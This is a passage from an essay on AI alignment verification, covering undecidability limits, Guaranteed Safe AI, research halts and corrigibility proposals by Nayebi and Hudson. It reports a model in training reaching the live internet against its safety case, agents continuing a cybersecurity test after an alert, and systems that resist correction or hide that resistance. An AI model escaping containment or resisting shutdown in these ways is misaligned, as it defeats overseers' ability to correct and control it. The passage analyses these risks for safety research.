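There are far too many situations to check every one, although real computers' limited memory and time make this possible in principle. A network that takes n bits of input has 2ⁿ possible inputs. For 100 bits, or about twelve letters of text, checking a billion inputs a second would take 40 trillion years. Franco and Gershenson prove that a verifier that can only observe an agent's responses may need to examine (B + 1)^L + L − 1 situations, where the agent remembers L entries and each is a whole number from 0 to B. With ten single-digit entries,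 that is about ten billion situations, and each further entry multiplies the number by about ten. Analyzing the agent's full description can help in particular cases, but probably not in the worst ones.

These are all worst-case results. They show that no method works, or works quickly, on every system, but they don't show how hard it is to verify a particular one. For example, nobody can write a program that determines whether any given program will stop, but any programmer can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop. Developers can also choose to build systems that are easier to verify.

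Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe a simple safeguard in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default. This safeguard doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, but the judge is hard to write. Engineers can write one that keeps a robot arm inside a marked area, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably recognises good advice. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions.

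Yao argues that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong objective would search for loopholes that ordinary use rarely reveals. Yao also calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. These are good reasons to want guarantees. But Yao's conclusion that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible doesn't follow from worst-case results, because some systems may be both safe and easy to verify.

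### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to provide such guarantees, called Guaranteed Safe AI. As Großmann describes it, the approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The undecidability results do not rule this out, because the verifier does not need to give the right answer about every possible system. Developers can refuse to use any system that lacks a proof, even if some of those systems are safe.

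Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on the specification and the world model. Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. Then people can conclude only that the chance of harm is below about 1%, and a more rigorous proof would not lower that bound. OpenAI had a similar problem in September 2026, when its safety case assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, but the model reached it.

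An accurate world model is plausible for a warehouse robot or a chemical plant, but much less plausible for an AI that advises governments, because the model would have to predict how people respond to the advice. Engineers would also have to revise the model as the world changed, so alignment would need some continuing correction even under this version of the property view.

### The clock presses on both views

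Solving alignment first works only if people can find a solution, check it and accept it before somebody builds a system too powerful to correct. Faster AI progress leaves less time for this, just as it leaves less time for a correction cycle.

AI might shorten F by doing some of the research, but MIRI considers it unsound to plan on using unaligned AI to align a superintelligence. MIRI thinks the work could easily take "multiple generations of researchers".

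MIRI is no more optimistic about C. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could tell a good solution from a fatal one. Few experts could do so, and someone would have to pick them out from many people with incentives to oversell their favourite proposals. The organisation running the programme would also have to be willing to reject every proposal at first. MIRI calls this an organisational and bureaucratic problem as well as a technical one. Solving alignment first therefore depends on institutions with good judgement, much as the process view does.

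Checking a solution would be slow even with the right experts. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers need evidence that dangerous behaviour is absent even when someone tries to provoke it, so the 0.1% of cases a system failed matter more than a score of 99.9%. If a system passes N independent tests, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/N. To show that it fails less than once in a billion decisions, they would need about three billion tests without a failure, and even those would be weak evidence about situations unlike the tests. A mathematical theory of alignment might be quicker to check because computers could check its proofs, but people would still have to decide whether its definitions captured what they wanted.

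MIRI wants to lengthen D with a halt that lasts at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. This plan depends heavily on governments agreeing on the halt, enforcing it and maintaining it for as long as the research takes. Carlsmith doubts that a pause could last for decades, and MIRI itself thinks it extremely unlikely that the world has time for generations of research.

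### Does a solution have to arrive only once?

The two views require different amounts of delay, because people need to find a solution only once but must keep making corrections. If researchers need ten years to solve alignment and dangerous systems are three years away, a seven-year halt would be enough. Suppose instead that people rely on correction, each cycle takes a year, and capability would otherwise double every four months. Making developers wait for one full cycle per doubling adds eight months each time. After 11 doublings, the total delay is more than seven years, and it keeps growing for as long as AI improves. Anyone confident that researchers could finish in ten years would have good reason to prefer the halt.

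This comparison assumes that the solution stays valid, but it may not. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that for a broad class of self-modifying systems, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next modification. People would have to verify the system again after each change, and unless the system paused, it would act unverified until they finished.

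Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow AI, which no longer changes in what it does, can keep a certificate of safety indefinitely. That claim is too strong to cover every general system. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that the theorem may not apply if people restrict a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes. If they have proved that each of these preserves safety, the system can keep changing and stay certified. But it can't adopt any improvement that nobody can prove safe, and a developer in a race would be reluctant to accept that limit.

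Solving alignment might therefore mean finding a method once and applying it to each new system. That would still be a large gain if the method were reliable and took only days to apply. But every developer would have to use it, including those that could move faster without it. Enforcing this would again require institutions that can find developers that don't use it and stop them in time.

### Making today's mistakes permanent

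A lasting solution could also preserve its designers' mistakes. In 1950, British law criminalized sex between men. If developers had perfectly and permanently aligned a powerful system with the values behind that law, later generations might have been unable to repeal it.

Developers could instead solve alignment by choosing a goal that leaves people free to change their minds, but they would have to state that goal correctly before the system became too powerful to correct. Any mistake in the goal would matter more if their method were better at making goals last.

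### Systems that accept correction

A middle position asks for less. Developers would not try to give a system all the right values, but would build it to accept correction and then correct it as they learned more. Researchers call such a system corrigible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates five criteria that Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors proposed in 2015. A corrigible system:

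- shuts down when people ask it to
- does not prevent people from shutting it down
- does not try to bring about its own shutdown
- ensures that any systems it creates also accept shutdown
- otherwise pursues its task normally

Nayebi proposes an agent with five scores, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi weights the scores so that success at the task cannot make up for a loss on the other four, and proves that in a simplified game with one decision, such an agent always waits for a person's approval before it acts.

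Waiting for human approval would be slow. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. At a minute each, one person would have needed 29 forty-hour weeks to approve them all. AI could do some of the approving, but people would then have to know that this AI was itself corrigible.

Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the chance of failure over many steps when the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, but this guarantee is weak for long tasks. Its conditions can hold only if the agent is extremely short-sighted, valuing a reward one step later at less than an eleventh of the same reward now. At a twelfth, the bound is 13 times as large for two steps as for one, 157 times as large for three, and over three million times as large for seven. The true risk may grow much more slowly, but the theorem does not prove this.

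*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible. The agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block changes to its goal at no cost, so it gains nothing by actually blocking them. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in gridworlds (simple simulated environments) and in language models given the idea in their prompts.

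Hudson's agents are also designed to be short-sighted. This helps if MIRI is right that systems will resist correction when they plan far ahead. Hudson argues that the method need not reduce performance, but companies want AI for long and complicated projects, and success in gridworlds is weak evidence that the method would perform well on those.

The limits described above apply to verifying corrigibility. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever violate the criteria. Checking a limited number of steps can be fast, but doesn't show what the agent will do afterwards. Developers could repeat the check, provided the agent had not already done something irreversible.

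Corrigibility also might not last through self-improvement. Nayebi would build the five scores into the agent and have every agent it creates inherit exact copies of them. That could work for an agent that launches copies of itself. But when AI helps to build a new model today, the model's dispositions come largely from its own training, so developers would have to check each new model again. Hudson's method helps with only part of this problem, by discouraging an agent from deliberately modifying itself. Corrigibility may not need to be perfect, since it seems reasonable that people could repair small faults in a system that mostly accepts correction. But that doesn't seem reasonable for a fault that makes the system hide its resistance.

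Corrigibility does not make a system beneficial either. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the criteria for a single decision and still do more harm than good. To show that the proposed agent is beneficial, Nayebi has to assume that people switch it off whenever the evidence suggests that letting it act would be worse. OpenAI's staff did not do this on 27 June 2026, when they let the cybersecurity test continue despite an alert. Corrigible agents would have stopped when told to, but nobody told the agents in the test to stop.
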